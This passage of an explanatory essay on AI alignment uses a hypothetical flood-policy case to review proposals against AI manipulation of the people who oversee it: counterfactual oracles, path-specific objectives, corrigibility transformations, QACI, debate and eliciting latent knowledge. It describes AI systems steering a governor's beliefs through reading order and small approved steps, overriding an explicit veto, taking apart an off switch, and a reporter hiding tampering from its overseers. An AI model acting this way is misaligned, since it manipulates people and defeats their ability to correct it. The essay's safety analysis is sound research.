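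Stuart Armstrong had already found this loophole. His 2015 paper *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* proposes a rule called "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the AI does, the probability it expects to assign to a value in the future must equal the probability it assigns to that value now. The paper then shows that the rule has to hold conditional on every fact, such as which project is cheaper, and not just overall. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the full rule, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

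The same paper lists ways an agent could get the answers it wants from people. It could choose whom to ask, or wait until they are tired. If it has to generalize from simple examples, it could use the lever or the push version of the trolley problem, depending on the reaction it wants. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that this last method would work even on philosophers.

### Paying for a convenient answer

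A riggable agent may even choose an action that is worse by the standard of every one of its possible goals. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career it ends up with. Asking the father would be better by both the banker's standard (10 to 9) and the doctor's (1 to 0). The child asks the mother anyway, because it expects to finish as a banker with 9 points rather than as a doctor with 1.

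Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does it when following its best policy. If the process is riggable, the goals can always be relabelled, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the best policy does it. A riggable agent can therefore avoid sacrificing reward only because of the particular goals it has, and a designer who doesn't yet know those goals can't count on them to prevent it.

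The researchers also trained agents on a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and stays half banker and half doctor if it asks neither. A second agent pursues whatever the mother *would* say if asked, and the researchers treat that as the correct goal.

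| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the correct goal | Reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, equally likely | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

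In the first row, the ordinary agent has learned what the mother will say, but it has to hear her say it before its goal changes, so it wastes four moves. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer, and when the parents disagree, it pursues the wrong career.

The second row is the most worrying for the governor. The agent can foresee that either parent would tell it to become a doctor. As long as it doesn't ask, half of its goal is still to be a banker, so the money counts for 5. Similarly, an AI that finds relocation easier and foresees that the governor will choose defences could gain by moving the families before the governor finishes reading.

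### Aiming at what the governor would have said

The repair that Armstrong and colleagues propose is easiest to see with an envelope. If you tell an AI to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that goal, but if you tell it to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. The repair is to tell it to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour *if you had never switched the AI on*. The AI can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

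The researchers show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one in this way. The designer chooses a default policy, and the AI's goal becomes whatever it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | default policy, μ) P(R | h).

The second agent on the grid works like this. Its default policy is to walk straight to the mother, and her answer counts as correct only because of that default. If the researchers had made walking to the father the default, the same kind of agent would have gone south for the stethoscope and earned 0.9 in the first row of the table.

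A *counterfactual oracle* applies the idea to forecasts. An oracle, in this sense, is an AI that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding its answer from everyone on a few randomly chosen occasions, which they call erasures. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. On all other occasions, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. If F is the quantity in question, o the answer, S a proper scoring rule, and I_E equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

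I_E × S(F, o).

The oracle does best by reporting E(F | erasure), the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the forecast. It gets no reward when its forecast can influence people, so it can't gain anything from a self-fulfilling one.

Later papers present the design in different forms. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes a coin toss between a "read mode", in which the oracle gets no reward, and a "reward mode", in which nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws two copies of the world and places the reward only in the copy where nobody reads the answer. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so no real answer has to be erased, but the answers are only as good as the AI's model of that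 world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the original design by training a small neural network as an oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The oracle's error fell to zero for the forecasts nobody read, but not for the published ones. For that company, a published forecast would have had to be 10.5 to be correct, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

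The design needs someone to find out the right answer in each erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. For the valley, some governors would have to reflect without seeing the AI's forecast, and the scoring system would have to record their verdicts. Their staff also must not ask a second AI to replace the hidden forecast, because if the first AI foresaw that, it would forecast the verdict of a governor whom the second had influenced.

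### Holding the person's state fixed

A counterfactual oracle only answers questions, but an AI that carries out the order also has to act. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to let an AI act on the world without rewarding it for influencing a person's mind.

They call part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle (it is hard to say what we want it to be like) and manipulable (deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm). Political beliefs are one of their examples. The governor's view of the valley also fits, because there is no agreed ranking of the views a governor might hold, and the AI can change the governor's view just by reordering two documents.

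The method starts from a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what and special nodes mark the AI's decisions and rewards. The AI may have an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. In the valley, two chains run from the AI's choices to its score, one through the state of the villages and the other through the governor's state of mind. The designers want to keep the first and cut the second.

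Let a be the AI's action, ā a default action, and Z the delicate state. An ordinary AI maximizes

U(a, Z_a),

where Z_a is the state that the person ends up in because of a. A *path-specific objective* replaces this with

U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the state the person would have been in after the default action. The AI still gets credit for what it does to the valley, but the scoring assumes that the governor's mind took its default course.

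Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 because the ice cream has melted by then. The short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and collects 10. The path-specific objective scores the agent as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way for 1.

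A designer could just penalize the push in this case. The method is for cases where nobody can write the penalty because they can't say which changes to a person's views would be bad. Farquhar and colleagues also show that the method covers several earlier proposals, including that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the delicate state is the process that determines the AI's goal.

### The baseline carries the verdict

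Both repairs require designers to measure the AI's influence against a *baseline*, the default course of events. Carroll and colleagues respond to any claim that an AI influenced someone by asking, "relative to what?" For example, the AI's score could be the chance that the governor, in the baseline state, would endorse what it does.

| Baseline | Score for relocation | Score for defences | What the AI does |
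|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stays silent and the governor reflects alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either, since they tie |
| The staff give their usual briefing, engineers first | 0.8 | 0.2 | Relocates the villages |
| The staff give their usual briefing, residents first | 0.3 | 0.7 | Builds the defences |

The AI can't change any of these scores by rearranging its own file, so it no longer has a motive to steer. But the verdict now depends on which row the designers pick. Silence seems the most neutral baseline, but it gives the AI no guidance. The staff's usual briefing gives clear guidance and has the advantage that it would have happened anyway. However, the staff may put the engineers first only because the engineers' office is down the corridor. A counterfactual oracle has the same problem, since its forecast depends on what the staff do during an erasure.

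Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set a baseline. The most principled is to work out how the person's state would change under some trustworthy default policy, such as the staff's briefing. If that is too hard, designers can use a rule of thumb for how that state tends to change, or freeze it at its present value. In the valley, the three baselines could easily differ. A governor who leans slightly towards defences on the morning of the order might be fairly sure to favour relocation after the staff's briefing, and governors in general might drift towards relocation as the rainy season approaches.

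A baseline can also build in mistakes. Suppose the staff's briefing understates the height of the last flood, and the AI corrects the figure. The real governor now knows the right figure, but the AI still has to satisfy the hypothetical governor who believes the wrong one. Designers could choose a better baseline, such as a protected period of deliberation, but they would then be deciding how the governor ought to reflect.

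The repairs still help. An AI that maximizes endorsement can search a hundred reading orders for one that makes the governor almost certain to agree, but a fixed baseline removes its reason to search. People choose the baseline, and they can do so publicly, before anyone knows about a particular valley, and apply the same one to every governor. This is a large improvement if the worry is that an AI will tailor its influence to one person, but it helps much less with the worry that the governor had no settled verdict to begin with.

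### Influence without a motive

An AI with no motive to change the governor's mind may change it anyway. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate state must be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

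Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives with a simulated system that recommends articles to ten types of user. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever topics they see, so an ordinary recommender gradually makes their tastes more predictable. When the recommender was trained with path-specific objectives that treated those tastes as delicate, they still changed, but more slowly, and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing users the topics they already liked.

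Farquhar and colleagues guess that political beliefs are relatively stable because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. A governor who gets nearly all the evidence from one AI lacks that protection. The valley case also assumes that the governor's views are unstable, so even an AI that arranges the file purely for clarity can change the verdict.

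Accidental influence can also become part of the baseline. In the ice cream example, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by mistake. It then took the short way on purpose, because the scoring now treated the person being in the water as the starting point. They think this is often what we want, since an agent should respond to the world as it finds it. But if designers freeze the governor's current views before each new decision, the standard for judging the next action will include any change the last file made to those views.

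### What experiments can't measure

Path-specific objectives also require designers to know what the governor would have thought under the baseline. An experimenter could estimate the average effect of reading order by giving some governors the dossier first and others the testimony. But a path-specific score combines the real effects of the AI's action on the valley with what the same governor would have thought without that action.

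Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't in general measure these combined effects. Suppose the AI moves the families out this year and the governor judges the result next year. The empty villages reduce the damage from the next flood, which should count, but they also change how the governor feels about relocation, which shouldn't. No experiment can separate the two effects, because the flood would have to hit empty villages while the governor saw them still occupied.

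A simulation can estimate the baseline if its assumptions about the governor are right. But the predictor is probably the only system that can simulate the governor well enough, so the AI might have to supply the estimate used to score it. Auditors couldn't check that estimate against events, because the baseline never happened. Designers would also have to draw the causal diagram, observe psychological states at least in part, and decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues describe that last decision as a complicated ethical one. If the designers marked every belief as delicate, the AI would get no credit for any benefit from explaining floods to the governor.

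### Forecasts that people will read

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) considers forecasts that people do read, and objects that a counterfactual oracle's answer "describes the wrong world" because it describes one where nobody reads the answer. This objection is strong if the governor wants to know what will happen next, but weaker if the AI is trying to find out what the governor would have endorsed without the AI's influence, since that question is already about a hypothetical world.

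Heitzig's proposal allows forecasts to influence people but stops the oracle from choosing among several forecasts that would each come true. The oracle instead reports a range set by a rule fixed in advance. If a higher forecast never lowers the true chance, and announcing a range never moves people further than announcing some number within it, then one end of the range is the chance of the event if the oracle says nothing. The other end is the fixed point that the oracle would reach by starting from that chance and repeatedly correcting its forecast for the forecast's own effect.

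For the deferential governor, forecasts of 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854 would each be accurate. The rule gives the following reports:

| Chance of relocation if the oracle says nothing | What the oracle reports |
|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.146 to 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.854 |

The oracle has no discretion left, but a difference of 0.02 in the baseline moves the report from one side of the question to the other. Heitzig recognizes that the baseline can confine the answer to one group of forecasts, and offers a version that includes every self-consistent forecast. For this governor, that version would report a range of 0.146 to 0.854, which is even-handed but so wide that the governor learns almost nothing from it.

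Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, design training to give the predictor no incentive to make its own forecasts come true. The predictor learns from a fixed body of data, and nothing in training may reward it for what happens when people use its forecasts. Developers also may not choose between versions of the predictor by their accuracy after deployment, since that could favour a version that influences events to match its forecasts. They argue that a dangerous predictor would need many coordinated errors, and that nothing in the training would favour such errors. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions that include this argument.

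This would deal with a predictor whose objective favors governors who are easy to predict. But if most of the governors in the data read the engineers first, even a disinterested predictor will forecast relocation. Bengio and colleagues also limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false. "The governor will endorse relocation after reading the dossier first" is such a claim, but "the governor would endorse relocation on reflection" may not be until somebody specifies the path of reflection.

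When several forecasts would each come true if made, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate software that follows explicit, audited criteria. Heitzig notes that one criterion they suggest is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. In the valley, the auditors would have to answer the governor's question themselves to apply this criterion.

### When the real governor objects

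An AI that serves a hypothetical governor may have little reason to listen to the real one. Suppose, consistent with the valley case, that 30 of a hundred governors would endorse relocation in either reading order, 20 would endorse defences in either order, and 50 would side with whichever document they read first. The AI's baseline is the staff's briefing, which puts the engineers first. The real governor happens to read the testimony first, thinks about it for a month, and forbids relocation.

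This AI treats the order only as evidence of what the hypothetical governor would have said. The order rules out the 30 governors who always favour relocation. Of the 70 who remain, 50 would have endorsed relocation after the staff's briefing. The AI is therefore still 71% confident that its target is relocation, and unless something else stops it, it will move the villages against the governor's explicit instructions.

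Learning more about the commander may make this worse. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), agents update their beliefs about a human's preferences by watching the human. As they become certain of those preferences, they stop finding it worthwhile to be supervised by someone who makes mistakes. An AI that predicts its commander very well would reach that point early.

Even if the real governor can overrule the AI at any time, the AI can probably still influence its own objective. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the governor's veto can change the AI's goal, the AI can gain by preventing the governor from wanting to use it. So the designers seem to have to choose between an AI that can't influence its goal and an AI that the governor can correct.

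Armstrong had suggested a way around this in the 2015 paper, which is to compensate the AI for being corrected. When a correction replaces its old goal u with a new goal v, its score becomes

v − E(v | correction) + E(u | no correction).

If the AI expected 10 points from relocating the villages and now expects 7 from building defences, it receives the 3-point difference. It expects the same total whether or not it is corrected, and whichever correction it gets, so it has no reason to seek a correction, resist one or steer the governor's verdict. But an indifferent AI won't protect the means of correcting it either, and Armstrong notes that it might take an off switch apart if it needed the materials. It would also give up anything that counts only under its future goal for a tiny gain under its present one.

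*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a newer way to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts corrections. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent all further changes to its goal without losing any reward, then pursues that predicted reward myopically, without planning for later rewards. Since the prediction already assumes that no changes will occur, the AI gains nothing by actually preventing them. Hudson shows that the resulting goals give the AI an incentive to let people override it in the middle of an action, and reports that they led to corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and in language models given the goals in a prompt.

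With a goal like this, the AI should stop when the governor forbids relocation, so the governor can correct a bad baseline as well as a bad plan. But a governor who read the dossier first, because it made the file clearer, will probably see nothing to correct.

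## Rules for how the reflection is conducted

A veto helps only if the governor notices that something is wrong. Designers could instead set rules before the reflection starts, such as who may speak to the governor, how much the governor's views may change in one step, and how many different reading orders must lead to the same conclusion. These rules would apply whatever the AI's motives, so they could limit accidental influence as well as deliberate steering.

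### Protected deliberation

The simplest rule is to exclude the AI from the reflection. Christiano's 2012 proposal for indirect normativity starts with a mathematical description of one person's brain and a description of a computer with unlimited power. The AI's score is the number this person would output after using the computer for as long as they liked to work out what they value. The AI tries to make that number as high as possible. Nobody has to run the process, because the AI only has to reason about how it would turn out.

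In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a short summary of the proposal, Christiano says that people facing a possible catastrophe should focus on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. He also warns that nobody would want to run an AI with exactly the values it defines. He still thinks a precise definition is useful because it lets people raise precise objections, as his readers did.

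One reader pointed out that a person shut in a box for years with a moral question might become mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by building a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, perhaps including copies of themselves. The reader answered that the process could then be chaotic, since early decisions about the environment would affect later ones. In the valley case, a simulated governor who starts by creating a team of engineers may reach a different verdict from one who starts by creating a village. Isolation stops the AI from choosing between these paths, but the verdict may still depend on which one the governor takes.

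The person inside would also soon realize that their situation was hypothetical. Christiano expected this to change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter. Another reader worried that if people are partly selfish at heart, the simulated ones would eventually tell the AI to look after them instead of people outside the simulation.

The isolation could fail even if the AI never sends a message. To choose a good score, the simulated person may want to predict how the AI will respond to it. If they simulate the AI, its behaviour can influence their answer. Readers suggested that the person should accept no input and avoid running any model of the AI, at least until they know how to do it safely. This prevents the AI from influencing the answer, but the person then has to give instructions without knowing how the AI will carry them out.

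A precise definition also doesn't guarantee that the AI can forecast anything from it. One reader imagined replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original data. The goal would be the same in principle, because an unlimited search could find the scans that match the code. But a real AI could not work out from the code that the person objects to torture. Christiano answers that the AI could use people's understanding of each other, or ask them. Asking would put the AI back in contact with people whose answers it can influence.

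### Delegating to tomorrow's self

In a later version, the reflection takes place in ordinary life. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this version in an appendix. It assumes that an AI can truthfully answer simple questions about what will happen to people, such as whether they will be safe and fed.

The governor looks at the possible governors of tomorrow, one for each course of action the AI is considering, and picks the one they would most trust to take over. If one has missed a meal and another has eaten, the governor will probably pick the second. The AI then predicts whom tomorrow's governor would pick for the day after, and so on for a long time. The last governor in the chain should have learned enough to judge questions that today's governor can't. The AI chooses its present action by predicting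 how much that last governor would like it.

Nobody in the chain has to judge a distant future directly or sit in a box. The AI can't predict the last delegate's opinions in detail, but Christiano and colleagues think it rarely needs to. It mainly has to keep people safe and gather resources that they can use once they know what they want. This assumes that people are willing to wait while the AI provides only the basics. The governor has to do something about the valley before the next flood, so the last delegate may come too late.

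Small errors in choosing delegates could also add up until the chain ends somewhere terrible. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk and compare the chain to a bucket brigade. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they have always had to hope that this will turn out well. The comparison is fair if the errors are accidental. But ordinary life doesn't usually include an adviser who can foresee where each handover leads and decides which ones to offer.

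The ARC report adds the safeguard that the people who evaluate a future should not be the people who live in it. If they were the same people, an AI might make them happy with whatever it did, because that could be easier than doing anything useful for them. Instead, a governor in one possible future would judge another future by asking the AI what happens there.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, questioned Christiano about this design. Dai doubted that the AI could predict delegates who live in very unlikely futures, since an AI can be powerful without that ability. Dai also asked how anyone would get the last delegate's advice about today, when that person would be busy with their own life. If the AI made a copy of the delegate and explained the situation, the copy would know that it wasn't in the real world, so the later design would share a weakness with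 the 2012 one.

Christiano replied that ideally each person would only say what they want for their own future. If the AI couldn't provide it, the AI would treat this as a reason to have acted differently earlier. The delegates wouldn't have to compare their world with any other, or even know that the AI was making the comparison.

But Christiano conceded that the strong form of this idea probably can't work. People may become wiser and realize that something in their past was bad. If they report it, the AI will choose a different past and they will never exist, so they have a reason to say that all is well. People might also look for signs that a particular future is their own and favour it over the others. He thought this problem was even worse for many other ways of defining values.

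In the valley example, suppose one possible governor has spent ten years in a district where the AI relocated the villages, and another has spent ten years behind a flood wall. Each will probably approve of their own district but may disapprove of the other's, because the first has come to care more about safety and the second more about the villages. Separating the judges from the worlds they judge stops the AI from gaining by making people easy to please, but it can't make either governor impartial.

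### A question put to the past

Tamsin Leake's proposal puts the question to someone the AI can no longer influence. Its target is counterfactual, like those in the previous section, but the proposal also specifies how the person reflects. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake calls the central device a question-answer counterfactual interval.

Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a very large file of random data, and the user opens it. If the file contains a question, the user has to write an answer. In reality, it will look random and nothing more happens. The AI's goal refers to what the user *would* have written if the file had contained a particular question. The file also helps to identify the user mathematically, because such a long random sequence is unlikely to occur anywhere else.

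Leake fixes the first question in advance, for example "please produce an action that saves the world", because an AI that could choose the question might word it to get the answer that made its job easiest. The user's answer becomes the question in another run of the same interval, so the user can pass notes to another version of themselves and think for as many runs as they need. They end the process by giving an agreed phrase, followed by a mathematical formula for scoring the AI's possible actions. The AI then picks one action and halts.

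Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* adds protections against impostors. The definition favours the matching file closest in time to the original, in case someone later plants a copy. Each answer also carries a signature computed from the answer and its question, which helps find the right answer in the mathematics.

One objection is that the AI would be stuck with the values of somebody in its past. Leake answers that a reasonable user would ask for a future in which people can go on reflecting and changing their minds, rather than one governed forever by the user's present tastes.

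The proposal deals well with one part of the governor's problem, since the AI can't choose the reading order. The governor can tell the next version of themselves what to read, and the final formula can use records that designers collected before the launch. But every run starts from the same morning. If the governor had just come from a meeting with the engineers, the meeting is still fresh in the thousandth run, whereas in ordinary life it would have faded. So the verdict may depend on which day the designers chose.

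### Small steps that the governor approves

ARC's chain and Leake's interval both move by small steps. In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Christiano defended this approach more generally. Almost any process can produce people who approve of it afterwards, but he hoped to avoid this problem with "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The governor only has to approve of the next change, while they can still understand it, rather than a distant, unrecognizable self.

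This would rule out sudden conversions. A governor who refuses to stare at a glowing spiral won't become someone who is glad to have stared at it. The method also works well at the beginning, when the next steps might be to sleep, eat and correct a wrong figure. Christiano admitted that it quickly becomes less useful once people have fixed the most obvious problems, because they then face hard questions about which way of reflecting is best.

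In the valley case, that happens almost immediately. The AI suggests reading the engineers' dossier and then the testimony, and the governor agrees each time. Four times in five, the governor then approves relocation. If the AI had proposed the documents in the opposite order, the governor would have agreed to those steps too, and probably approved defences. Approving a step doesn't mean preferring it to the steps the AI could have proposed instead.

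Many approved steps can also add up to a change that the governor would have rejected if the AI had proposed it all at once. Suppose the governor has a 0.5 chance of endorsing relocation and would object to any conversation that changed that chance by more than 0.03. If the AI raises the chance by 0.02 in each conversation, it will reach 0.8 after 15 conversations without an objection.

Staff who kept a record of the conversations might notice the steering. If each conversation were equally likely to move the governor either way, 15 moves in a row in the same direction would happen only about once in 16,000 sequences. But the AI could take 75 conversations, with 45 moving the governor towards relocation and 30 towards defences. The governor would still end up at 0.8, and chance alone would produce a shift at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Even a one-sided record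 wouldn't prove steering, since someone learning about a real danger may also keep moving the same way.

The AI has some control over the approvals it receives. Armstrong's 2015 paper on value selection describes how an AI that learns from people's answers might use leading questions, deliberately ambiguous language, or words that it understands differently from the people it asks. It might also ask when people are especially alert, if alert people give the answers it wants. For example, the AI could ask the governor, "Shall we look at safety next?" and treat a yes as approval for a month of flood simulations that the governor never had in mind.

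Designers could ask the governor at the start to set a limit on the total change. With a limit of 0.1, the AI in the example would have to stop after five conversations. But a governor who began with no knowledge of floods would have to stop learning just as early, unless someone could say which changes count as learning.

They could also send scouts ahead. One suggestion is to simulate several copies of a person, who explore a risky line of thought in a locked room. A supervising copy reads their conclusion only if they all pass a lie-detector test while saying they met no dangerous idea. This might catch a scout who knows that something went wrong. But an altruist converted by the egoist novel would pass, because they sincerely believe the book enlightened them.

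Adding supervisors wouldn't obviously solve this, because somebody can always ask for another check. Carlsmith imagines an endless army of copies of himself, none of whom can move until their own supervisors arrive.

### Acting only where the paths agree

The governor's approval of one path doesn't show what would have happened on the others, so another rule requires the AI to compare the paths. Yudkowsky uses *spread* to mean unpredictability in the extrapolation, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. He distinguishes this from *muddle*, in which a person contradicts themselves, for instance by not wanting the banana if they get it and complaining if they don't.

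Where spread is large, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave people's options open and wait for them to decide. When spread and muddle become too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess. It should then call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, so that any failure is visible and safe.

A simple version of this rule lets the AI act on an option only if its chance of endorsement is above 0.5 in every reading order. In the valley case, neither option passes, because the chance for relocation falls to 0.3 when the testimony comes first and the chance for defences falls to 0.2 when the dossier comes first. The AI must then return the question to the governor. An AI that wanted relocation could no longer get it just by putting the dossier first.

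Comparing paths also gives some protection against manipulation that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, that leads its viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer can't find anything wrong with their own reasoning. But beforehand they would have been indifferent between seeing this advertisement and many others, and almost all the versions of them who saw a different one think making paperclips is a bad way to spend a life. That disagreement is a warning sign even if nobody knows how the advertisement worked.

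This method relies on successful manipulation being rare unless someone searches for it. It would help against an AI that searched a thousand files for the one most likely to produce relocation, because a file that gave relocation a 0.99 chance would stand out against an average of 0.55 for ordinary files. But neither of the valley's two basic reading orders is an outlier, since each makes up half of the comparison.

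Unusual conditions can also be the good ones. Christiano and colleagues suppose that most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad in ways an observer couldn't detect. The few people who breathed normal air would then look like the victims of manipulation. They propose starting with the average but giving special weight to conditions like those in which humans evolved. They don't want to favour whatever happens by default, because the default may include other people's manipulation. This is sensible for air, but it is less clear whether a dossier or a neighbour's story is the more natural way to learn about a flood.

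Somebody also has to decide which paths to compare. If the rule requires 80% of them to favour relocation, an AI that writes the list could meet that threshold by including eight variations on reading the dossier first and two on reading the testimony first. Requiring every path to agree prevents this, because one dissenting path is enough to stop the AI. But an AI that checks many paths will then hardly ever act. If 95% of all paths support an option, 10 paths sampled at random will all agree about 60% of the time, and 100 will all agree less than 1% of the time.

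The villagers also face a risk while the AI waits for the governor's possible selves to agree. If the valley has a 4% chance of a serious flood each year, the chance of at least one during a three-year delay is about 11.5%.

Yudkowsky reduces the paralysis by setting a lower bar for preventing things than for making specific things happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Similarly, a moderate chance that the governor would later regret the outcome could be enough to stop the AI from demolishing the villages, but not enough to make it build a wall. However, either project can be described as prevention, because relocation prevents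 drownings and defences prevent the loss of the villages. An AI that chooses how to describe the projects could apply the lower bar to the one it prefers.

### Opposed advisers

When the question returns to the governor, someone still has to present the evidence. One possibility is *AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, each trying to win over a human judge. The hope is that defending a falsehood will be harder than exposing it, so the judge can reach a good answer they couldn't have found alone.

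Debate would help if the governor's AI left out the height of the last flood, because an opponent would have a reason to mention it. The ARC report includes a simpler, related idea, an AI critic that points out how a person's judgement may be mistaken. Christiano and colleagues accept that the critic may often leave people too uncertain to judge, as long as they stay confident in enough cases to train an honest system. They expect criticism to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will believe.

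In the valley case, neither document contains anything false, so the opponent may have nothing to expose. One debater also has to speak first, and if the opening speech influences the governor as much as the first document does, the choice of who opens matters as much as the reading order did. Both debaters have an incentive to find whatever moves this governor most, so the result could depend on which project offers better material for a speech.

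A cheaper form of opposition could use people. The governor could ask one deputy to read the dossier first and another to read the testimony first, without discussing it. If each deputy responds independently and with the same probabilities as the governor, they will disagree 62% of the time:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

If the two deputies disagreed, the governor couldn't tell from that which one was right, but it would be a sign that the documents might not settle the question. Both deputies would have read the documents, so the governor wouldn't have to trust the AI's forecast of what another reader would have thought.

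### Telling the governor about the other path

The AI could also disclose the problem once the governor reaches a provisional verdict, by saying, "If you had read the residents first, you would probably have chosen defences." This seems fairer than silence, because the governor learns something important that neither document contains.

But it is also one more message, and different governors will respond to it differently. Suppose a fraction s of them reverse their verdict when they hear it, and the rest keep theirs. The chance of relocation is then

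0.8 − 0.6s with the dossier first, and

0.3 + 0.4s with the testimony first.

| Share who reverse their verdict | Relocation, dossier first | Relocation, testimony first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

If a fifth of the governors change their minds after the AI's honest disclosure, the influence of reading order falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If half do, it disappears, but the verdict is then as unpredictable as a coin toss. If 70% do, the order effect reverses, so an AI that wanted relocation would put the testimony on top, wait for the governor to choose defences, and then make the disclosure.

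So disclosure is another step on the path, and a capable predictor can take its effect into account. Requiring disclosure in every case, at a fixed time and in fixed words, would give the AI less control, because it couldn't save the message for governors it wanted to change. But it could still choose the reading order with the message in mind.

The governor may still be better off knowing. If they believed that careful reading had revealed the right answer, they would have little reason to look further. Once they know that the answer depended on the reading order, they can look for other grounds, such as which project is easier to undo, or ask the villagers to decide. Carlsmith thinks that a person's hypothetical selves can't tell them what to value unless the person chooses to let them. On that view, the governor learns from the disclosure that there may be no verdict to discover and that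 they have to choose.

### Checking that the AI kept to the rule

Some of these rules leave evidence that the governor can inspect. For example, staff can log every message that enters a protected deliberation, and a public lottery can decide which debater speaks first. Other rules depend on questions that only the AI can assess, such as whether it compared a fair sample of paths or what the governor would have concluded on a different path.

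The governor could ask the AI. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is mainly about whether people can trust the answer. In its example, an AI guarding a diamond in a vault predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose pictures look best. A plan that tampers with the camera could look perfect while a thief takes the diamond. The AI must in some sense represent the tampering, since it predicted the pictures correctly, so Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions about what really happened.

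People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. In those cases, an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that has learned to say whatever a human would believe after seeing the pictures. The two differ only when the humans are fooled, which is when the honest answer matters. Similarly, an AI could learn to tell the governor that it sampled the paths fairly whenever an auditor checking its records would think so.

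Christiano and colleagues looked for signs that could distinguish the two reporters. Suppose an innocent-looking action makes tampering likely, and people don't know this but see that the diamond looks safe surprisingly often after that action. A reporter that imitates them will treat tampering and successful protection as rival explanations. In one example, it gives each about a 25% chance but gives only a 0.5% chance that both happened, compared with about 6% if they were independent. An honest reporter wouldn't create this artificial conflict. Designers could penalize the conflict in training, but the researchers also describe how a dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to hide it.

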